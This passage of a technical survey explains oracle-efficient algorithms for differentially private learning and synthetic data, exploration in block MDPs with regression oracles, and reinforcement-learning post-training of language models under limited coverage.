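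Neel and colleagues suspect that it does not, and they proved a partial result for algorithms that, like the perturbed minimum, add noise to the mistake counts and publish the exact minimiser. Such an algorithm can also learn online if it is rerun each round on all the examples so far, because privacy means that one more example hardly changes the choice, and FTPL relies on the same kind of stability. But Hazan and Koren proved that oracle-efficient online learners cannot have low regret in general. Neel and colleagues extended this bound to a single hard class of $N$ hypotheses. For that class, any efficient private algorithm of this form must add noise that grows as a power of $N$, whereas the exponential mechanism needs only about $\log N$ records. An algorithm of another form might avoid the barrier. *Small Loss Bounds for Online Learning Separated Function Classes* (2025) also treats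 oracle efficiency in online and private learning together.

The definition of oracle efficiency also has a loophole. If ERM is NP-hard for some class, a learner can encode any problem in NP as a data set and have the oracle solve it, which lets the learner run the exponential mechanism in polynomial time. Neel and colleagues consider this an abuse of the model, because real heuristics are unlikely to solve such artificial data sets. They would prefer a definition that requires the oracle to work only on data like the lender's own.

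### Optimisation without a separator set

*Oracle Efficient Private Non-Convex Optimization* (Neel, Roth and colleagues, 2019) removed the need for a separator set. Each hypothesis is a vector of weights $w$ on a grid, and the algorithm adds a random linear function of $w$ to the total loss, as FTPL does. The privacy proof again shifts the noise to favour the published vector, this time by moving it in that vector's direction. This shift could favour a longer vector pointing almost the same way even more, so the algorithm gives every vector an extra coordinate that makes them all the same length.

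The researchers tested the method on 15,682 people from the Adult data set, half of them with incomes above $50,000. They used Gurobi, a commercial integer-programming solver, to minimise the number of mistakes directly. The new algorithm and the perturbed minimum were both far more accurate than private logistic regression, even though the researchers had chosen the features to suit logistic regression. The new algorithm was consistently better than the perturbed minimum. Gurobi solved every problem, often quickly but sometimes slowly, and the researchers found it difficult to use more than 30 features. They ran the algorithm without the conversion, so its privacy depended on Gurobi's answers being optimal.

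A second algorithm handles continuous weights. It averages the results of many noisy oracle calls, then adds noise to the average. The oracle may miss the optimum by up to a stated amount $\alpha$, and the final noise increases with $\alpha$. The accuracy proof, unlike the privacy proof, requires a convex loss, because without convexity the average of two good solutions can be a bad one. The lender would notice a bad average when it tested the model, but it would not notice a solver error larger than $\alpha$, which would invalidate the privacy guarantee.

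With convex losses, one can prove how accurate the solver is. *On the Gradient Complexity of Private Optimization with Private Oracles* (2025) describes an algorithm that is private if a non-private solver reaches high accuracy on strongly convex problems. When the loss is also smooth, standard solvers provably reach that accuracy, and they do so in nearly linear time if the loss is smooth enough.

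### Synthetic data

The lender may want to publish a *synthetic* data set instead of a rule. This data set contains invented borrowers but gives nearly the same answers as the real one to many queries, such as "What share of borrowers have a job and no earlier default?" We can treat the search for such a data set as a zero-sum game. One player proposes synthetic records, and the other looks for queries on which those records give wrong answers. At an approximate equilibrium, the synthetic data answer every query to within a small error.

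*Dual Query* (2014) arranges the game so that the solver never receives private data. The query player keeps multiplicative weights over the queries and draws a few of them at random, which is a private operation. The solver then has the hard step of finding a record that does well on those queries. Because it uses only the queries already drawn, a bad solver can make the synthetic data inaccurate but cannot leak anything. The algorithm gave useful answers on artificial data with more than 500,000 attributes, with about 30 minutes of computation in addition to the hours needed to evaluate the queries. However, its running time is proportional to the number of queries, so it cannot handle all $2^d$ conjunctions of $d$ attributes when $d$ is large.

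Neel and colleagues gave the first oracle-efficient algorithm that can. In their version, the record player uses a form of FTPL, and the query player searches for the worst query with the perturbed minimum. The record player's solver needs no certificate, because it sees only queries that the other player has chosen privately. The table gives the error bounds for conjunctions, ignoring constants and logarithms:

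| Method | Error bound | 20 attributes, a million records, $\varepsilon=1$ | Private if the solver fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best inefficient method | $d^{3/4}/\sqrt{\varepsilon n}$ | 0.009 | uses no solver |
| Perturbed minimum | $d^{11/8}/\sqrt{\varepsilon n}$ | 0.06 | no |
| Perturbed minimum with the conversion | $d^{7/4}/(\varepsilon n)^{1/3}$ | above 1 | yes, with certificates |

*New Oracle-Efficient Algorithms for Private Synthetic Data Release* (Vietri, Tian and colleagues, 2020) presents three more algorithms that remain private however badly the solver performs. In the paper's experiments, the algorithms were more accurate than a leading method, the High-Dimensional Matrix Mechanism, when there were many queries and $\varepsilon$ was small.

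In games like these, each oracle call that searches the private data uses up some privacy. With $T$ searches, the total $\varepsilon$ can be $T$ times that of one search, or about $\sqrt T$ times if we allow a small $\delta$. Keeping the total fixed over more rounds therefore requires more noise in each. *The Cost of a Reductions Approach to Private Fair Optimization* (Alabi, 2019) studies this effect in fair learning, using an oracle that is itself private. For a relaxed form of equalised odds, its algorithm needs asymptotically less data than an earlier private method.

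### Public data

Many classes have no small separator set, and some cannot be learned privately at all. Block, Bun and colleagues (2024), in *Oracle-Efficient Differentially Private Learning with Public Data*, get around both problems with unlabelled records that need no protection, perhaps from people who agreed to share them. For classification, the algorithm does the following:

1. Take $m$ public records, label them at random and give them Laplace weights with scale $2m/\varepsilon$.
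2. Call the ERM oracle on these and the private records together.
3. Keep only the labels that the resulting hypothesis gives to the public records, and discard the hypothesis itself.
4. Call the oracle again to find a hypothesis that fits those labels, and publish it.

Two hypotheses may agree on every public record and still differ elsewhere, so publishing the first hypothesis could reveal something about the private data. The labels on the public records are safe to publish, because any two different lists of labels differ on at least one record and so the argument for separator sets applies. The second hypothesis depends only on those labels, so it is also safe to publish.

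The published hypothesis is accurate if the private population is smooth with respect to the public one, in the same sense as for smoothed adversaries. Privacy does not require this condition, so borrowers keep the same protection even if the two populations are too different. The lender then gets a poor classifier, which it can detect on its own records.

For a class of VC dimension $d$ and excess error $\alpha$, Block and colleagues' method needs on the order of $d^2/(\varepsilon\alpha^5)$ private records. Halving the error therefore takes 32 times as many records, compared with four times as many for a private learner with unlimited time. The sample size for their algorithm for general real-valued predictions has a factor of $\alpha^{-14}$, so halving the error takes about 16,000 times as many records. They leave open whether an oracle-efficient algorithm can match the rate of a learner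 with unlimited time.

Privacy in these algorithms still depends on the oracle. Block and colleagues point out that Neel, Roth and Wu's conversion can make the classification algorithm robust, but only with a certifiable solver. A lender that uses a neural network as its oracle does not meet this requirement, because the network does not certify its solutions.

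## Reinforcement learning: choosing the right oracle

In most of the problems so far, the choice of oracle was fairly obvious. To compete with the best hypothesis in a class, a learner calls an optimiser for that class. In reinforcement learning, each decision also affects what the learner sees next, and researchers have proposed several oracles without agreeing on one. Rohatgi and Foster (2025), in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, argue that because every oracle is an assumption, we should look for the weakest one that is enough.

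### A robot with a camera

Suppose a robot explores a building in *episodes* of $H$ steps, starting each episode at the entrance. At every step it receives a camera image $x$ and picks one of $A$ actions. No two images are identical, but only a few facts matter, such as which room the robot is in and whether the next door is open. These facts make up the *hidden state*, which has $S$ possible values.

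In a *block Markov decision process* (block MDP), the current hidden state and the action determine the probabilities of the next hidden state, and each hidden state produces its own random images. No image can come from two states, so a *decoder* $\phi^*$ maps every image to its state. The robot is given a class $\Phi$ that contains $\phi^*$, such as all neural networks of a certain size, but it is not given $\phi^*$ itself and never observes the states.

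With the decoder, the robot could estimate a small table of transition probabilities and plan its route. The number of episodes it needs is polynomial in $H$, $A$, $S$ and $\log|\Phi|$ even without the decoder, however many images are possible, but the computation is difficult.

The robot must decide what data to gather before it can fit anything, so accurate prediction is not enough. Suppose the building has a chain of 20 doors. At each step, one of two actions opens the next door, and the other sends the robot into a dead end for the rest of the episode. A robot that acts at random gets through all 20 doors about once in a million episodes. Until then it has no images of the last room, so no regression oracle can help it there. A robot that could recognise the rooms would need only about 40 episodes, because it could test both actions at one door before moving on to the next.

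The goal of exploration is a *policy cover*, a small set $\Psi$ of policies that reaches every hidden state $s$ at every step $h$ about as often as possible:

$$\max_{\pi\in\Psi}\Pr_\pi[s_h=s]\;\ge\;\max_{\pi}\Pr_\pi[s_h=s]-\varepsilon .$$

Once the robot has a cover, it can use regression to learn which actions to take. It collects data at the last step using the cover, uses regression to predict each action's reward from the image, and picks the action with the highest prediction. It then does the same for the step before, adding the reward it now expects from the last step, and works back to the entrance. A contextual bandit problem has only one step, so random actions provide good enough data without a cover.

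### OLIVE

In 2017, Jiang and colleagues published OLIVE, an algorithm that needs only polynomially many episodes. It searches over policies $\pi$ and value functions $g$, where $g(x)$ predicts the total reward still to come after image $x$. In each round it solves

$$\max_{g,\pi}\ \hat{\mathbb E}_{D_0}[g(x)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Big|\hat{\mathbb E}_{D_i}\big[A\,\mathbf 1[a=\pi(x)]\,(g(x)-r-g(x'))\big]\Big|\le\tau\ \text{ for every }i .$$

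$D_0$ contains images from the entrance, so OLIVE picks the pair with the highest predicted reward. Each constraint requires that, on average over one earlier data set, $g(x)$ equals the immediate reward $r$ plus the prediction for the next image $x'$. OLIVE then runs the policy and stops if the policy is close to optimal. Otherwise, OLIVE collects new data with it and adds a constraint.

Dann, Jiang and colleagues (2018) proved in *On Oracle-Efficient PAC RL with Rich Observations* that OLIVE is not oracle-efficient unless P = NP. They considered the simplest case, where the robot sees the hidden state directly and can store values and policies in small tables. The usual oracles then run in polynomial time. For instance, a CSC oracle only has to add up the costs of each action in each state. But OLIVE's optimisation problem is NP-hard even in this case, so if polynomially many oracle calls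 could solve it, P would equal NP. The difficulty comes from OLIVE itself, because other algorithms solve these small problems efficiently.

Dann and colleagues also gave an oracle-efficient algorithm, VALOR, for buildings where the same action in the same room always leads to the same next room. VALOR searches the tree of action sequences. To avoid exploring the same room twice, it calls a linear programming oracle to find the highest and lowest values that value functions consistent with past data could give the images at the current point. If the two are nearly equal, VALOR uses that value and goes no further down the branch. Because the functions can also agree by chance about a room that VALOR has never visited, it tests its finished policy and explores further if the reward falls short of the prediction.

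With ten hidden states per step, ten steps, four actions and an error of 0.1, VALOR's bounds are about 10,000 CSC calls but $4\times10^{16}$ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The method must also be able to return to a hidden state by repeating the same actions, which may not work if, for example, a door sometimes sticks.

### Exploration is harder than prediction

Later algorithms handle random transitions, but almost every new one required its own oracles. Several need an oracle for min-max problems, where one set of variables minimises a loss while another maximises it. Gradient methods are much less reliable on these problems than on ordinary minimisation, so Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024) asked in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* whether an ordinary regression oracle could be enough. Reinforcement learning in block MDPs is at least as hard as regression, so a regression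 oracle would be a minimal assumption.

Their negative answer relies on a cryptographic assumption about *learning parities with noise*. Let $k$ be a secret string of $n$ bits. Each example consists of a random string $u$ and a bit indicating whether the number of positions where $u$ and $k$ are both 1 is odd. This bit is wrong with probability $1/2-\delta$. The assumption is that the time needed to find $k$ grows faster than any polynomial in $1/\delta$. For suitable $\delta$, finding $k$ is then much harder when the bit is right with probability $1/2+\delta^2$ than with probability $1/2+\delta$.

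A two-step example shows how exploration leads to the harder problem. The hidden state $b$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The robot picks an action $a$, also 0 or 1, and the next state is $b+a$, where $1+1=0$. An image from state $b$ has three parts:

$$\big(u,\ \ \langle u,k\rangle+e+b,\ \ \mathrm{Enc}_k(b)\big).$$

Here $\langle u,k\rangle$ is the parity bit, $e$ is a noise bit that equals 1 with probability $1/2-\delta$, and $\mathrm{Enc}_k(b)$ is an encrypted copy of the state. Anyone who knows $k$ can decrypt the state, so this is a valid block MDP. To reach state 0 every time, the robot must choose $a=b$, so it must learn to read the state from the image.

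In regression, each image comes with a label. If the label equals $b$ with probability $1/2+\varepsilon$, adding it to the second part of the image cancels $b$ and leaves a parity bit that is right with probability $1/2+2\delta\varepsilon$. The robot has no labels and can only compare the two images from one episode. Adding their second parts and the known action also cancels $b$, but it combines two noise bits, so the resulting parity bit is right with probability $1/2+2\delta^2$. With $\delta=0.01$ and labels that equal $b$ 75% of the time, the parity bits are right 50.5% of the time in regression but only 50.02% of the time for the robot.

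In this small example, random actions still reach each state half the time. Golowich and colleagues' full construction uses many steps to make random actions explore badly. For any constant $C$, they construct block MDPs where exploration takes at least $(HAS\log|\Phi|)^C$ times as long as regression on data from the same environments.

They also proved that a regression oracle is not enough when the robot only needs to maximise a known type of reward. Their proof uses environments where any two fixed sequences of actions produce the same distribution of hidden states at every step. The robot therefore can't begin to recognise the kitchen by training a model to tell apart the images that follow different actions, as it could if one action led there more often than another. Unless it can already decode the images, it can't construct labels that depend on the hidden state, so the oracle's answers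 don't help it. Assuming that certain pseudorandom functions are very hard to break, any algorithm needs either exponential time or a regression oracle with exponentially small error.

Regression is enough in some easier cases, such as when actions have predictable effects or when existing data covers every part of the environment.

### One image or two

Rohatgi and Foster identified an oracle that is both necessary and sufficient for exploration. They distinguish between two regression problems:

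- In *one-context regression*, the learner predicts a label from one image, and the label's average depends only on that image's hidden state. For example, it might predict whether the robot will reach its charging station from here under a given policy.
- In *two-context regression*, the learner predicts a label from a pair of images, and the label's average depends on both hidden states. For example, it might predict whether the second image came directly after the first or from a different episode.

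Their exploration algorithm builds on an earlier one called HOMER. Suppose the robot already has policies that cover all states at step $h$. To cover step $h+1$, it does the following:

1. For each action $a$, collect real pairs, which consist of an image at step $h$ and the image that followed it after $a$. Collect an equal number of fake pairs, in which the second image comes from another episode with a random action.
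2. Use two-context regression to predict whether a pair is real.
3. Put two images from step $h+1$ in the same group if they get nearly the same predictions with every action and every image in a sample from step $h$.
4. For each group, invent a reward for reaching it, and train a policy to collect that reward by working backwards as before.

The best possible prediction in step 2 is

$$\frac{P(x'\mid x,a)}{P(x'\mid x,a)+F(x')},$$

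where $F(x')$ is the probability of image $x'$ among the fake pairs. Suppose turning left in the hall leads to the kitchen 60% of the time, and 20% of the fake pairs end in the kitchen. Both $P$ and $F$ also contain the probability that the kitchen produces this particular image, but that factor cancels, so the prediction is $0.6/(0.6+0.2)=0.75$ for every image of the kitchen. Images of two different rooms can end up in the same group too. This does no harm, because the ratio of $P$ to $F$ is then the same for both rooms, and any policy that reaches one room as often as possible does so for the other as well.

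To show that this oracle is necessary, Rohatgi and Foster use an exploration algorithm to solve two-context regression. Given data $(x_1,x_2,y)$, they simulate a robot that sees $x_1$ and then picks a number $a$ between 0 and 1 as its action. It next sees $x_2$ with probability $1-(a-y)^2$ and otherwise a blank image. For example, picking 0.9 leads to $x_2$ with probability 0.99 if $y=1$, but only 0.19 if $y=0$. A policy that reaches some hidden state as often as possible must therefore predict $y$ well whenever $x_2$ comes from that state. The exploration algorithm returns such a policy for every state, and they then use one-context regression to choose which policy's prediction to use for a given $x_2$. The proof requires that two special states are always recognisable, which is a mild condition on the class.

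A simulated robot may also be able to *reset*, which means returning to any earlier image and trying another action. One-context regression is then enough. The learner stores some images, resets to them many times and trains a separate model for each stored image and action. One model might predict whether a new image came from stored image 7 after a left turn. Because the stored image is fixed for each model, the model needs only the new image as input. Without resets, the robot sees each image only once, so it has only one example to train that image's model.

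| Oracle | Episodes only | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| One-context regression | necessary but, under cryptographic assumptions, not sufficient | sufficient; a version with noiseless labels is necessary |
| Two-context regression | necessary and sufficient | sufficient, but stronger than needed |

These results concern policy covers. It is still unknown whether a robot that only wants a high reward also needs two-context regression.

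They also depend on the block structure. In a *low-rank* MDP, the transition probability is an inner product of $d$ features of the current image and action with $d$ features of the next image. The probability of a particular next image no longer has to factor through a hidden state, so the cancellation can fail. Rohatgi and Foster constructed low-rank MDPs where one-context regression takes polynomial time but, under an assumption related to lattice problems, exploration does not, even with resets. Their proof uses a chain of doors like the one above, with images based on Tiegel's hard examples for agnostic learning of halfspaces.

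Work in 2026 has focused more on the number of oracle calls. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Double Oracle Efficiency in Policy Optimization* (2026) gives an algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt T$ over $T$ episodes when the states are visible and few. The algorithm needs only $O(H\log T)$ calls to an estimation oracle and a planning oracle, much as FALCON needs few regression fits for contextual bandits. For a type of low-rank MDP with known features, its regret is of order $T^{3/4}$. *Breaking the Computational Barrier* (2026) studies low-rank MDPs and compares the computation different oracles require by converting it into the number and accuracy of supervised-learning calls.

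### Sampling from a language model

Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve language models after their initial training on text. A model receives a prompt, such as a theorem to prove, and writes a response, which a verifier scores. This is a contextual bandit problem in which every possible response is an action, so there are too many actions for a learner to list. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, use an oracle that draws a response from the pre-trained *base model* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ instead of solving an optimisation problem.

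The learner wants a high reward without moving too far from the base model. It maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The best policy is then

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

*Coverage* measures how well the base model already covers the responses that this policy would give:

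$$C=\sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} .$$

A small $C$ means good coverage. Suppose a correct proof earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, the base model writes a correct proof once in 10,000 attempts, and $\beta=0.1$. The best policy succeeds 69% of the time, so $C$ is about 6,900, which is of the same order as the number of attempts the base model needs to find a correct proof.

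Foster and colleagues count reward queries and samples separately, because checking a response may take much more work than generating it. Their results cover models that adjust the base model through $d$ fixed features of the response, which is like training only the last layer of a network. With suitable algorithms, the number of reward queries need not depend on coverage, but the number of samples must. If one good response is hidden among a huge number of others, a learner must draw about $C$ samples to find it, unless it searches blindly through exponentially many adjusted models or queries the reward of a large share of all responses.

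Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, comes close to this limit in two phases:

1. Draw many pairs of responses from the base model, but query the rewards of a pair only if the difference between their features is unlike the differences recorded so far. In $d$ dimensions, this can happen only a limited number of times.
2. Repeatedly fit a linear reward model to the data, and sample responses that it rates highly by drawing from the base model and rejecting most of the draws. Ignore the model's predictions where phase 1 gathered too little data. Query the rewards of the chosen responses and add them to the data.

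The number of samples is polynomial but enormous. With $d=100$, an error of 0.1 and the values from the example, the bounds are about a million reward queries and $7\times10^{17}$ samples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Many other methods change only the training objective and query rewards for responses drawn directly from the current model. Foster and colleagues proved that, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of satisfiability, no such method can both use few reward queries and run in polynomial time, even with good coverage. This result doesn't apply to SpannerSampling because it filters the base model's responses before querying any rewards.

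Coverage of whole responses can be very poor even when the base model is nearly right about every word. If it gives each of 100 correct *tokens* (words or parts of words) half the probability that the best policy does, $C$ is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Foster and colleagues give a second algorithm for which the work needed depends on the largest ratio for a single token, which here is only 2. It can restart generation from any partial response, which is equivalent to a reset, but it requires the best policy to have a simple form at every token. *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (2026) isolates the effect of such access by keeping the feedback fixed and changing only how the learner may query the model.

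### Tests of coverage

In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) found a similar limit for policy gradient methods, the standard way to train language models on rewards. In their simplified model, each prompt has one correct response. If the base model gives that response with probability $\alpha$, a policy gradient method needs on the order of $1/\alpha+1/\varepsilon$ reward queries to raise the probability to $1-\varepsilon$, ignoring a factor that depends on how clearly the features separate right from wrong tokens. If the base model does no better than random guessing, the number of queries can grow exponentially with the length of the response.

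Feedback after every token removes this exponential growth. With two choices for each of 30 tokens, guessing the whole response takes about a billion attempts on average, but guessing one token at a time takes about 60. In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's experiments, correct responses that initially had a probability near zero remained that unlikely when the model received a reward only for the complete response, but became more likely when it received feedback at each step.

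*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* tested this on a real model, Qwen3-8B.

In the 2026 paper, a model earned a reward only for producing an exact target string. Reinforcement learning succeeded after fine-tuning had made the string appear 42.8% of the time. The unmodified model produced the string 0.00% of the time and learned nothing. In a second task, which required a chain of reasoning, a model that had already seen the correct derivation soon reached about 85% exact matches, while the unmodified model stalled near 10%. These results agree with the theory, but they compare only extreme cases and do not show how much harder learning becomes as coverage gets worse.

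Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, tested whether a model can explore better by looking for variety, as SpannerSampling does. They summarise each response by a vector $h$, the average of the model's internal activations, and measure its novelty by

$$h^\top\Big(\lambda I+\sum_j h_jh_j^\top\Big)^{-1}h ,$$

where the $h_j$ belong to the responses chosen so far and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The score is high if $h$ points in a direction that the earlier responses hardly cover. When Tuyls and colleagues used it to decide which of a large set of responses to send to the verifier, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct became over 50% more efficient in its use of the verifier on four of the five sets of mathematics and coding problems.

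They also added the score to the reward during training. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved as many problems with 80 attempts each as the same model trained with GRPO, a common policy gradient method, solved with 256. GRPO had made the model better than the base model with a few attempts but worse with many, and the novelty bonus removed this drawback. Another method, which rewards unlikely correct responses, did slightly better on AIME with fewer than 64 attempts. Choosing varied responses reduces verifier calls but not computation, because the model still has to generate every candidate.
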